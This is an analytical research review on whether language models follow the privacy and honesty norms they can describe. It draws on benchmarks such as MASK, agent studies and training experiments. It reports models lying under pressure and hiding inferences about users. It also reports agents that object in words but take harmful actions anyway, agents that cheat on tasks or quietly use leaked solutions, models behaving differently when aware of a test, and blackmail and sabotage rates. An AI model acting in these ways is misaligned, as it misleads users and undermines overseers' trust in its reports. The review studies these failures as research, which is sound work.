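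*MPCI-Bench* (2026) compares how well models recognise privacy leaks with how often they commit them. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model that can process images, was good at judging whether sharing something would break a norm. But when it carried out the tasks itself, it leaked images in over 90% of the cases where it should have withheld them. GPT-5 leaked private information in 60% of such cases, through text in 20% and through images in 57%.

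Most image leaks happened because the model attached the picture itself. One explanation for GPT-5's results is that it shows restraint mainly in what it writes, not in which files it attaches. It may also have failed to notice what the pictures revealed.

Any restraint models have is easy to weaken. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so. This fits Bicchieri's account of social norms, but the agents may simply have been copying each other. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training on harmless material can break a model's ability to keep confidences.

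### A guess the model doesn't admit to

Suppose a user asks an assistant for travel advice, then asks if it knows whether they are a man or a woman. The assistant replies that it has no personal information about them, although it has already inferred their sex from their writing style and adjusted its advice. The reply might be tact, a learned formula or concealment.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied a similar case with three small post-trained models and 14,000 simulated conversations in which users mentioned foods, hobbies or traits stereotypically associated with a group. When a user then asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named that group at most 2% of the time. But after stereotypically Asian topics, a probe on Gemma 2's activations classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after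 neutral topics.

The guess also affected what the models wrote. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, Llama 3.1 wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) found that an internal signal from such cues correlated with changes in five models' recommendations (up to 0.87). Removing the signal often reduced the effect more than telling the model to ignore demographics did.

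Style can have the same effect as topic. In the forum post *What gives you away*, adding one emoji to a question about staying calm on a flight switched a small model's internal representation of the writer from male to female, and its reply focused more on anxiety. Pushing the representation back towards male removed the change. This is a single example, and the probe classified nearly everyone as male by default. Larger models can infer far more from style. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was tested on 34 recent papers and named a co-author for 76% of them from the main text, compared with 53% from the title and abstract.

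Tact would be a reasonable explanation if the model didn't volunteer an unreliable or unwelcome guess but answered when the user had good reason to ask. The reply "You haven't told me, and I'd only be guessing from how you write" is restrained without being misleading. "I have no personal information about you" may be literally true, since the model has no file on the user, but it suggests that the advice doesn't depend on who the user seems to be.

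A learned formula fits the evidence better than tact does. Some models in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study declined to state a user's group even when the user had just told them what it was, which serves no tactful purpose.

A model conceals a guess about the user if it denies the guess in order to hide it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses a model trained to conceal what it knows: it answers as if it knows the user's gender but never reveals this. An ordinary assistant can look much the same from the outside, because it also acts on a guess it doesn't admit to. But these studies don't show that ordinary assistants deny the guess in order to hide it. A model may be unable to report what a probe can read from its activations, in which case the denial is a mistake, though it still misleads the user.

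### Evidence from base models

Hardly any of this research tests base models, so we don't know how much pretraining contributes to restraint. Murthy and colleagues found that differences between Qwen and Llama in the cake test persisted whichever preference data they used. Pretraining might explain this, but so might the instruction tuning both models had received before the experiment. The four models in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), a study of privacy norms inside models, were also post-trained.

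The few direct comparisons of base and post-trained models disagree. Liu and colleagues' base models produced more false statements than the post-trained versions. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.20 for deception in a conversation about housing, while the post-trained version scored 0.52. The paper suggests that the base model may not have been able to engage fully in the strategic part of the task. Limited ability could explain both results, since a weak model may get facts wrong and also be bad at deceiving. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tests a related question, whether models put cultural norms or personal preferences first. Post-training moved Llama and Qwen towards preferences, and DeepSeek and Mistral towards norms.

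Models may learn to make the unadmitted guess during pretraining. *Inferred Author Gender as a Variable Affecting LLM Behaviour*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found that GPT-2, which was only pretrained, could estimate an author's gender in some contexts, and that the estimate seemed to influence what it wrote. The denial probably comes mostly from post-training, because people seldom have reason to say that they hold no personal information about their reader. Chatbots often say this, however, and recent pretraining text contains many of their conversations, so pretraining may teach some of the denial too.

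## Do models act on the honesty norms they can describe?

In the privacy tests, models that could tell a leak from a proper disclosure still leaked private information when they carried out the task themselves. To find out whether models also break honesty norms they can describe, researchers have to measure both what a model says about a norm and what it does when the norm applies. They have mostly measured these separately, and seldom for the same norm.

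### Predicting what people approve of

The best evidence that models can describe unwritten norms comes from research on everyday manners. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with 15 settings, such as a bus or a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. A group of 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the models had to predict each scenario's average rating.

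GPT-4.5, one of OpenAI's leading models in early 2025, was off by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 people were with their own ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were off by 0.76 to 0.87 points, and each was more accurate than at least 98% of the people.

The comparison favours the models, because they predicted an average while people gave their own opinions. The published standard errors imply that individual ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about two points. Someone who knew exactly what the average American thought, but personally disagreed by two points, would be counted as two points wrong. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but argue that a rating of appropriateness is mostly an estimate of the shared norm. The results show at least that the models can predict the consensus very well.

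The four models tended to misjudge scenarios in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. All four overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies. The researchers attribute this tentatively to reporting bias, since fiction shows the romance more often than the annoyance of people sitting nearby. All four also underestimated how acceptable people find mumbling at the movies. Mumbling is usually a fault, but it is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. Three of the four rated reading in church as far less acceptable than people did, perhaps because the models treated it as private reading during a service, while people thought of hymns and scripture.

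None of the 37 behaviours concerns honesty. The scenarios cover whether someone may talk in an elevator, but not what they may say there. Norms of honesty also depend on what the speaker knows, which doesn't matter when judging whether someone may whistle on a bus. The study is therefore strong evidence that models can learn unwritten norms in general, but only indirect evidence about honesty.

Strimling and colleagues attribute the models' knowledge of norms to statistical learning from text, but all four models had already been trained as assistants, so post-training may have contributed. Alizadeh and colleagues drew moral judgements from base models, which suggests that much of this knowledge comes from pretraining.

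### Telling a lie from a mistake

To test conduct, researchers need a situation in which a false answer would serve some purpose, and they need to know that the model isn't simply mistaken. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built 1,500 such cases. Each centres on a proposition that a reply can affirm, deny or complete with a number. One of the questions used to explain the method on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which tracks models' scores, is whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. The test has three steps:

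1. Apply pressure. A prompt written by a person puts the model in a situation where a false statement would help with its task. For instance, the model might have to write publicity for a zoo that wants visitors to expect a mammoth.
2. Elicit the belief. The researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in a neutral setting. For yes-or-no propositions they also ask two related questions. If the answers vary or contradict each other, they record that the model has no belief.
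3. Compare the two. Another language model reads the replies and records which version of the proposition each one asserts, if any. A program then checks whether the statement made under pressure matches the belief.

A reply that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie. If the reply avoids the question, or the model has no stable belief, the case counts as neither honest nor a lie. A separate accuracy score compares the belief with the facts. The researchers labelled 150 cases by hand to check the automated verdicts, which matched their labels 86.4% of the time.

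The cases vary in how they apply pressure. In some, the researchers give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else, so they don't need to ask what it believes. In others, they ask it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, to produce convenient statistics or to stand by something false that it said earlier.

MASK comes close to testing for outcome (c), a disposition to follow the norm, but it counts only false statements. A reply that misled the zoo's visitors by leaving something out would pass.

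### How often models lied

The table gives results, in percentages, for some of the models that Ren and colleagues tested. "Neither" covers evasions and missing beliefs. The last column, calculated from the published figures, excludes those cases and gives lies as a share of the remaining answers.

| Model | Accurate | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lies, of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 73 | 14 | 63 | 23 | 82 |
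| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 21 | 54 | 26 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 22 | 45 | 34 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72 | 22 | 28 | 50 | 56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 48 | 27 | 26 | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23 | 14 | 13 | 73 | 49 |

Every model was explicitly honest in fewer than half of the cases. The models also gave different answers to the same prompt. When the researchers ran each prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once in 63% of cases.

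Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The lower honesty scores partly reflect how the score works. Llama 3.2 1B told the fewest lies, but mainly because it seldom combined a stable belief with a clear answer. When it did, it lied about half the time. Excluding cases without a belief weakened the link between size and lying, and removed it on the stricter ten-attempt measure. So larger models may not be more inclined to lie, but their extra knowledge clearly didn't make them honest.

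The researchers also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers, using prompts designed to remove the pressure. Leaving aside evasions, its verdicts on whether it had lied matched the test's 83.6% of the time. GPT-4o could therefore usually recognise its own false statements, much as Ryle's poor chess player could recite the maxims he failed to apply. That doesn't prove it knew it was lying when it wrote them, because it may have noticed they were false only when it reread them.

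The second result, by contrast, shows that what models endorse does predict what they do to some extent, at least when one model is compared with another. Ren and colleagues had models choose between imagined outcomes, including honest acts such as returning a lost wallet and dishonest ones such as taking credit for a coworker's idea. From these choices they estimated how strongly each model preferred honesty. Models with a stronger preference lied less, with a correlation of about −0.52 over all the cases and a stronger one where the model had a belief. The same post-training may have taught both the preference and the behavior.

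### Is it lying or following instructions?

Unlike a publicist who writes a misleading advertisement, an actor playing that publicist isn't deceiving anyone. MASK leaves out obviously fictional prompts and tries to choose settings where the text might mislead someone. However, it builds the intent to deceive into its cases and doesn't check for that intent in the model's reply. According to Scale Labs, between 15% and 25% of the prompts in most categories directly ask the model to take a position against its belief, as do about half of those in the disinformation category. For these prompts, the test partly measures whether a model puts honesty above obedience.

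The rates are also a poor guide to how often models lie in ordinary use, because people wrote the prompts to draw lies from particular models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rates are more useful for comparing models, although the comparison may be unfair to the models the prompts targeted.

A small experiment suggests that the problem depends partly on which instruction dominates. When Ren and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling the model to answer honestly and truthfully, the share of cases without a lie rose by 12 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and by 9 for Llama 2 13B. But the woman on the parents' forum needed no reminder, so a norm that a model follows only after a reminder is a weak form of (c).

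### Later models

By October 2026, lies had become rare among the best models on Scale Labs' leaderboard, which scores models by the share of cases without a lie. Scores ranged from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% when it reasoned first, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 72%, Llama 3.1 405B 61% and Mistral Medium 3 43%. However, evasions and missing beliefs also count as cases without a lie, and they make up roughly 25% to 35% of most models' results. A model with a score of 95% may therefore have made an explicitly honest statement in only 60% to 70% of cases.

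Reasoning before answering helped some models. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72% to 82%, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that models chose honesty more often when they reasoned first. But OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 47% and 50% at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

Developers can evidently influence a model's MASK score. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, notes that xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, above the company's own limit of 50%. xAI replied that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training a model to be honest reduces how often it lies, and that the company trained Grok 4.1 this way.

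Honesty rates can also fall in later models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of tests that Anthropic published in April 2026, gives honesty rates on MASK of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, reports a lower rate for that model than for any other Claude model since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when the system prompt called for it. Its reasoning shows that it recognised such claims as false but went along with them, partly because it judged them "low-harm".

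This is the clearest example in the research on honesty of a gap between what a model says and what it does, since the model identifies the falsehood in writing and then asserts it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids even white lies. Mythos 5.1 endorsed that document slightly more than Mythos 5 did, but was less honest under pressure. The endorsement covers the whole constitution, however, so it doesn't directly measure how the model regards lying.

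In other tests Mythos 5.1 seemed more honest than its predecessors. In Anthropic's automated audit, which covered about 4,100 simulated investigations, it flattered users less and was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. One explanation is that the model distinguishes between misleading its user and writing something false that it has been told to write. People similarly accept made-up events in a novel but not in a newspaper, so whether the model's distinction is sound depends on who will read the text and what they will take it to be.

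A third test involved no instruction to deceive. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose solutions were in the files, for example in a later version of the software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user. Several other Claude models, including Opus 5, did so at higher rates. Most users would want to know that the model had found the solution instead of working it out, so not telling them is a failure of candour, though MASK wouldn't count it.

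Anthropic also had an automated investigator translate an early version's internal activations into words. In some transcripts, the investigator concluded that the model considered a caveat important but left it out of its reply. These transcripts came mostly from a set that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

### Stated values and choices

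*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) studied altruism rather than honesty, comparing how 24 models rated themselves with what they chose. Each model rated itself from 1 to 7 on 15 statements, then made 17 choices between self-interest and helping someone else, such as whether to relax on a free Saturday or help a neighbour move. It could answer only "A" or "B", so it couldn't choose a compromise.

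On average, the models' self-reported altruism was 77.5%, but they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. For 18 of the 24 models, self-reported altruism exceeded the actual rate by at least five percentage points. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, reporting 89% but choosing the altruistic option 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported 81% and chose it 85% of the time.

The average gap of 12 points is hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. The 77.5% is converted from an average self-rating of 5.65 out of 7, which isn't a prediction of how often a model will choose a particular answer. The prompts also asked for advice to a friend, so the model chose what someone else should sacrifice. In one scenario, a stranger is drowning and the friend can swim out or wait for help, and waiting may well be the better advice.

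A fairer question is whether models that claim to be more altruistic also act more altruistically, since this doesn't require the two scales to match. The correlation was 0.36, but with only 24 models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.66. The study is therefore too small to show whether a model's claims help predict its behavior.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, used a larger set of choices, based on 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote possible actions for each post. Each action expressed one of the ten basic values, such as security, benevolence or power, in a well-known psychological theory. Ten models and 47 people filled in a standard questionnaire about their values, then chose among the actions.

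The models' stated values correlated only weakly (0.32) with the values behind their choices. In a separate test, four models correctly picked the action that best fitted a named value 88.7% of the time. They did somewhat worse when they had to answer as a person who held that value, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy falling by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Since the models understood the values well and lost little accuracy when acting them out, the weak correlation must come mostly from something else.

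### What agents do

Questionnaires and multiple-choice tests record only what a model says. A model working as an agent can also use software tools, so its words and actions can contradict each other in the same reply. Lumen-bench gives agents harmful requests and records both. In 8.6% of the cases where the agent made a substantive tool call, it took a harmful action while also refusing or objecting. For example, an agent might write that it can't help someone read a colleague's private messages, but open them anyway.

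A user who read only the text of such a reply would believe that nothing had happened, so the reply is a failure of honesty as well as of safety. The figure leaves out agents that refused and did nothing, so the contradiction is rarer among harmful requests as a whole. Objecting and then complying is also different from refusing and then complying, because someone who complains about an order and then carries it out is not lying.

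Cheating on tasks is more common. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
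| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

An agent that cheats and presents the result as proper work misleads the person who asked for it, even if it makes no false statement. OpenAI reached the top only recently. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the evaluator METR had caught an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. The two tests use different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show how much OpenAI's models improved.

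All these developers pretrain on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it probably the same public text. Cheating rates as different as 0.8% and 62.8% therefore suggest that developers' later choices matter, such as whether training rewards an agent for passing a test by any means. This isn't proof, because the models also differ in size, ability and pretraining data, and a weaker model may cheat more because it can't finish the task properly. A convincing test would compare versions of one base model that differ only in post-training.

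Agents may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis of the internal activations of Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares a model with Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The published rates of lying and cheating could be too low if awareness makes models more careful, or too high if models treat a test scenario as unreal and harmless.

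### People have the gap too

One objection is that people don't live up to their stated values either. In Huang and colleagues' study, people's stated values correlated with their choices at 0.41, only slightly higher than the models' 0.32. Few would conclude from this that the participants had no values. A man who lies to his boss under pressure may still hold a norm of honesty and feel bad about breaking it, so a model that lies under pressure could hold one too.

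This is a fair objection to treating every lie as proof that a model can only describe the norm, but it holds only if the model's lapses resemble people's. Ren and colleagues tested only models. People might well refuse to write that a zoo has a mammoth, or they might agree to if the zoo paid them. Without a human comparison, a lying rate of 45% doesn't show whether GPT-4o was less honest than the people it learned from.

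The resemblance may also arise because people who write about honesty describe a higher standard than people follow when they write under pressure. A model trained on both kinds of text may learn to apply each standard in its usual context. It would then endorse honesty when asked about ethics but follow the lower standard when asked to write publicity. If so, the model learned the gap between what it says and what it does from human writing, and more of the same writing wouldn't close it.

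### Questionnaires may be the problem

A second objection is that questionnaires don't measure a model's values. Huang and colleagues' data support this objection. On average, people and models gave similar answers to the questionnaire (a correlation of 0.91) and made almost identical choices in the scenarios (0.99). Since two such different groups showed the same gap between their questionnaire answers and their scenario choices, the tests are probably responsible for much of it. For example, the options that language models wrote to express "power" may often have been bad advice that even someone who values power would reject.

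Models' answers to the questionnaire also varied more with the wording of the prompt than their choices did, so noise may partly explain the weak correlation. Noise may also affect the results for people, who gave the same answer to a repeated scenario only 69.4% of the time.

MASK largely avoids this problem because it compares two statements about the same fact instead of relying on models' descriptions of their values. The objection is therefore stronger against the studies of altruism and general values than against the evidence on honesty itself.

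### Failing to use neutral knowledge

A third possibility is that models are generally bad at acting on what they know, including norms of honesty. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied and colleagues (2025) tested models on bandit games, in which a player repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payouts. If one lever has paid an average of 6 over twenty pulls and another paid 5 on its only pull, a good player should probably try the second again, because one pull reveals little about it. The study found that models could compute the best choice by a standard rule and then pick a different lever, often the one that had paid best so far.

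A gap between knowing and doing can arise without any conflict of values, since a bandit game gives the model no reason to lie and no social norm governs which lever to pull. This could explain why the small model in NormGym that had learned to judge other characters' moves still couldn't complete its own tasks without a violation. It might also explain some cases in which agents refuse in words but comply in action, if one part of the reply fails to control the next.

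A failure to connect knowledge with speech explains the lies in MASK less well. In the neutral setting, the same models drew on their knowledge and gave consistent answers, so they could put the facts into words. They contradicted those answers when the prompt gave them a reason to. Mythos 5.1's stated reason was that the falsehood would do little harm. The lies look more like the result of a judgement that something else mattered more than honesty.

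### What the models have acquired

Outcome (a), the verbal surface alone, doesn't fit these results. A model that had learned only the wording of honesty couldn't identify its own false statements afterwards, as GPT-4o usually did, or note in its reasoning that a claim was false before making it. Leading assistants have at least (b), a working model of the norm. They are excellent at judging what people approve of in everyday manners, and they understand honesty well enough to recognise a plain lie. Researchers have tested less thoroughly whether they can judge finer points, such as how sure a stranger should be before posting a dose.

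Outcome (c) is only partly present. Most assistants say what they hold to be true when nothing pressures them to lie, and the best of them seldom lie on MASK even under pressure. But a strong enough instruction can override this disposition, and the disposition doesn't reliably extend to omissions, such as using a leaked solution without disclosing it. Bicchieri's account of social norms allows for a disposition that depends on circumstances, but it should depend on what others do and expect. In MASK, it often seems to depend on what the prompt asks for.

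Most likely, pretraining supplies the bulk of (b) and post-training determines how much of (c) a model has. The wide differences between assistants support the claim about post-training, as does xAI's report that training for honesty reduced lying. But the studies of MASK, altruism and stated values all tested finished assistants, so none measured how honest a model was before post-training.

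## What happens to honesty when the training text is changed?

A finished assistant has been through so many kinds of training that it is hard to trace its honesty to any one of them. Researchers can study the effect of text more directly by training copies of a model on texts that differ in one respect and comparing how the copies behave. Some change the pretraining text. Others use fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further on a small set of examples and costs much less. These experiments are the closest thing to causal evidence about what a model learns from text. Some of the texts state a lesson openly, some only show conduct that follows from it, and some show conduct that breaks it.

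### Telling a model how it behaves

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model can act on a description of a behavior without seeing examples of it. They invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned base models on sentences about them, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". They had the model answer English questions as Pangolin and checked whether it used German. Two of the other chatbots happen to concern honesty, as Albatross answers every question incorrectly and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest".

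When the training text repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, GPT-3 behaved as described at most 6% of the time. It did so 2% of the time without this training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. When 300 paraphrases replaced the repetitions, the figure rose to 17%. That is still low, but it suggests that a model needs to be trained on many wordings of a description before it can act on it, and human writing does state the rule against lying in many wordings.

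It was easier for the models to recall a description of a chatbot than to act on it. Even the smallest models learned to recall what each chatbot did, but larger models were better at imitating that behavior. GPT-3 is an old model, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about current models.

In a second experiment, the training text included two invented news sources that contradicted each other about 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included an unattributed description that matched one of the two sources. When three-quarters of these descriptions matched the source called TechNews, the model gave TechNews's version for 92% of the other 20 chatbots. It had learned which source to believe from how often each one matched the unattributed descriptions, much as the small models did in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. But this experiment tested only what the model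 recalled, not whether it would act on it.

A description that a model seldom acts on can still affect later training. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a model for writing positive film reviews, and rewarded it ten times as much for writing in German, which nothing in the prompt suggested. A model trained on text about Pangolin soon replied in German 88% of the time. A copy trained on the same text without the sentences about Pangolin never found the larger reward.

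### Documents about well-behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared 6.9-billion-parameter base models trained on text that differed in its content about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of artificial documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved well in one model's training text and badly in the other's.

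To test the models, the researchers described a situation to an "AI assistant" and asked it to choose between two actions. One was what its developers would want. The other, which the researchers call misaligned, would help the AI get its own way, for example by deceiving people, flattering them or hiding its abilities. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The researchers had written documents about situations like those in the first group of questions, but not the second.

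| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

The second column of results matters most, because the model could have learned the answers to the first group of questions from the documents it had for each one, about 2,800 per question. The drop from 40% to 6% in the second column shows that the model learned something more general than the right answers to particular questions.

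Part of the effect survived post-training. After identical post-training, and with a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Imitation can't easily explain that, and Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in post-training.

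As evidence about honesty, these results have two main weaknesses. First, the documents showed good conduct and also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the example from the effect of the reason. Second, the test was multiple choice. A model that picks "tell the developers" from two options has predicted what a good AI assistant would do, which is outcome (b), a model of the norm. It might still deceive someone when it has to write the message itself. The researchers also ran each version only once, and deception was just one of the topics they tested.

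OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a harder test from March 2026. The company took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, and used midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

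On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On most of the more realistic chat tests, including one for deception in conversations adapted from ChatGPT, the copies trained on the good and bad documents scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests of agents, the three were about equal on average. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have drawn the model's attention to AI misconduct. The experiment used far less of this text than Tice and colleagues did and added it only after pretraining, so it doesn't rule out a lasting effect from using more text or adding it earlier.

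### Giving the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model on examples of good conduct with training it on examples that also gave reasons for that conduct. In invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

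A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Training the model to give good advice improved its own conduct, whereas Ryle's adviser could say what good conduct is and still behave badly. The quality of the advice mattered. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to better fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%.

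Those principles are in the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training. It states the norms Claude should follow, including honesty, and gives reasons for most of them. Claude therefore learns about honesty from text written to teach it, as well as from writing by people who never mention it. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also found that improvements from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

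They also found that models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from chats that gave the same information. They suggest that a model trained to state unfamiliar facts in a chat may learn that the assistant makes things up. The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar argument about example answers that go beyond what a model knows. Models trained on the documents still gave different answers about "what Claude thinks" and "what you think", so they had learned some of the constitution as a description of someone else.

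Earlier training text can also determine what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily later training can undo such values. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter determines which crew should get each job, based partly on how few jobs each crew has had that year, and never mentions price. The researchers first trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on many documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest,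 so the examples were consistent with either following the charter or minimizing cost.

When the charter later called for a crew other than the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after changing 164 of the examples (2%) to show the dispatcher choosing the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and less often as the extra cost of doing so rose. In conversation, though, its answers showed about as much knowledge of the charter and support for it as the first model's did.

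Baines and colleagues in effect produced a say-do gap on purpose, using very few examples. An assistant that has read a great deal about honesty might likewise stop acting honestly after a few post-training examples that reward bluffing, yet still speak well of honesty. But the charter was an arbitrary procedure that the model had only just read about. People's support for honesty appears throughout the pretraining text, which could make it harder to override.

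Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed those clauses 53% of the time when it had been trained on documents about the charter, compared with 19% when it hadn't. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit was smaller when the documents described the two clauses but contained no examples of dispatchers applying them.

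### Reactions that don't state the belief

Most people who write honestly don't explain why, so an experiment is closer to ordinary text when its training examples show behaviour without explaining it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* begins with Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy, that a single core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and copes with them.

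The researchers had GPT-4o write brief first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. It wrote each set of about 340 reactions as a speaker with one of six beliefs: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word that named the belief. The researchers fine-tuned ten post-trained models on each set. They then gave the models a questionnaire, written by clinicians, that offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief.

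The models were trained only on immediate reactions, but the questionnaire also asked about other things, such as what the speaker would do next or why the event had happened. On these untrained questions, the models chose the reply that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Fine-tuning on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect. The researchers also divided the reactions into those that made the belief obvious and those that made it harder to guess. Training on the less obvious half had a smaller effect overall, but about the same proportion of that effect carried over to untrained questions.

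This is good evidence that a model can learn an unstated disposition from conduct alone. The disposition wasn't evident from the wording, and copying the reactions wouldn't have answered the new questions, so the model had to infer something the reactions had in common.

The training also changed how the models answered factual questions, even though the reactions contained no such questions. When "I don't know" was one of the options, models with the "incapable" belief chose it more often than models with the "capable" belief. Even among questions that both versions got right when they had to answer, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often.

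Suppose, with invented numbers, that each version can answer 60 of 100 questions. The "capable" version says "I don't know" to 3 of those 60, and the "incapable" version to 12. The second version sounds humbler, but it knows just as much as the first, so its nine extra admissions of ignorance are false. It is like a woman on the forum who has the leaflet open in front of her but says she isn't sure of the dose, because she thinks of herself as someone who gets things wrong. The model has learned to sound humble, but these admissions aren't honest because they don't depend on what it knows.

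Both versions may have answered some questions correctly by luck, and "I don't know" would have been a fair reply to those. But luck can't explain the difference between the versions, because they were about equally accurate when they had to answer. The study didn't measure faithful uncertainty, so it doesn't show how many of the extra "I don't know" replies were to questions the model doubted. A developer who counted only how often a model admits ignorance could easily mistake the "incapable" version for the more honest one.

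The effect also depended on how the training text presented the reactions. Llama 3.1 8B's answers shifted by 22 points when the reactions were presented as the model's own replies, 16.5 points when the same sentences were presented as the thoughts of a man called Sam, and 11.2 points when they were presented as examples on a therapy worksheet. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam more than those about themselves, and the reverse was true of models trained on their own replies.

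### Bad examples that spread

In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also behaves maliciously in unrelated conversations. The spread of beliefs in the previous experiment is a different effect. The models in that experiment gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of Betley and colleagues' questions, compared with 9% to 17% for models fine-tuned to show emergent misalignment.

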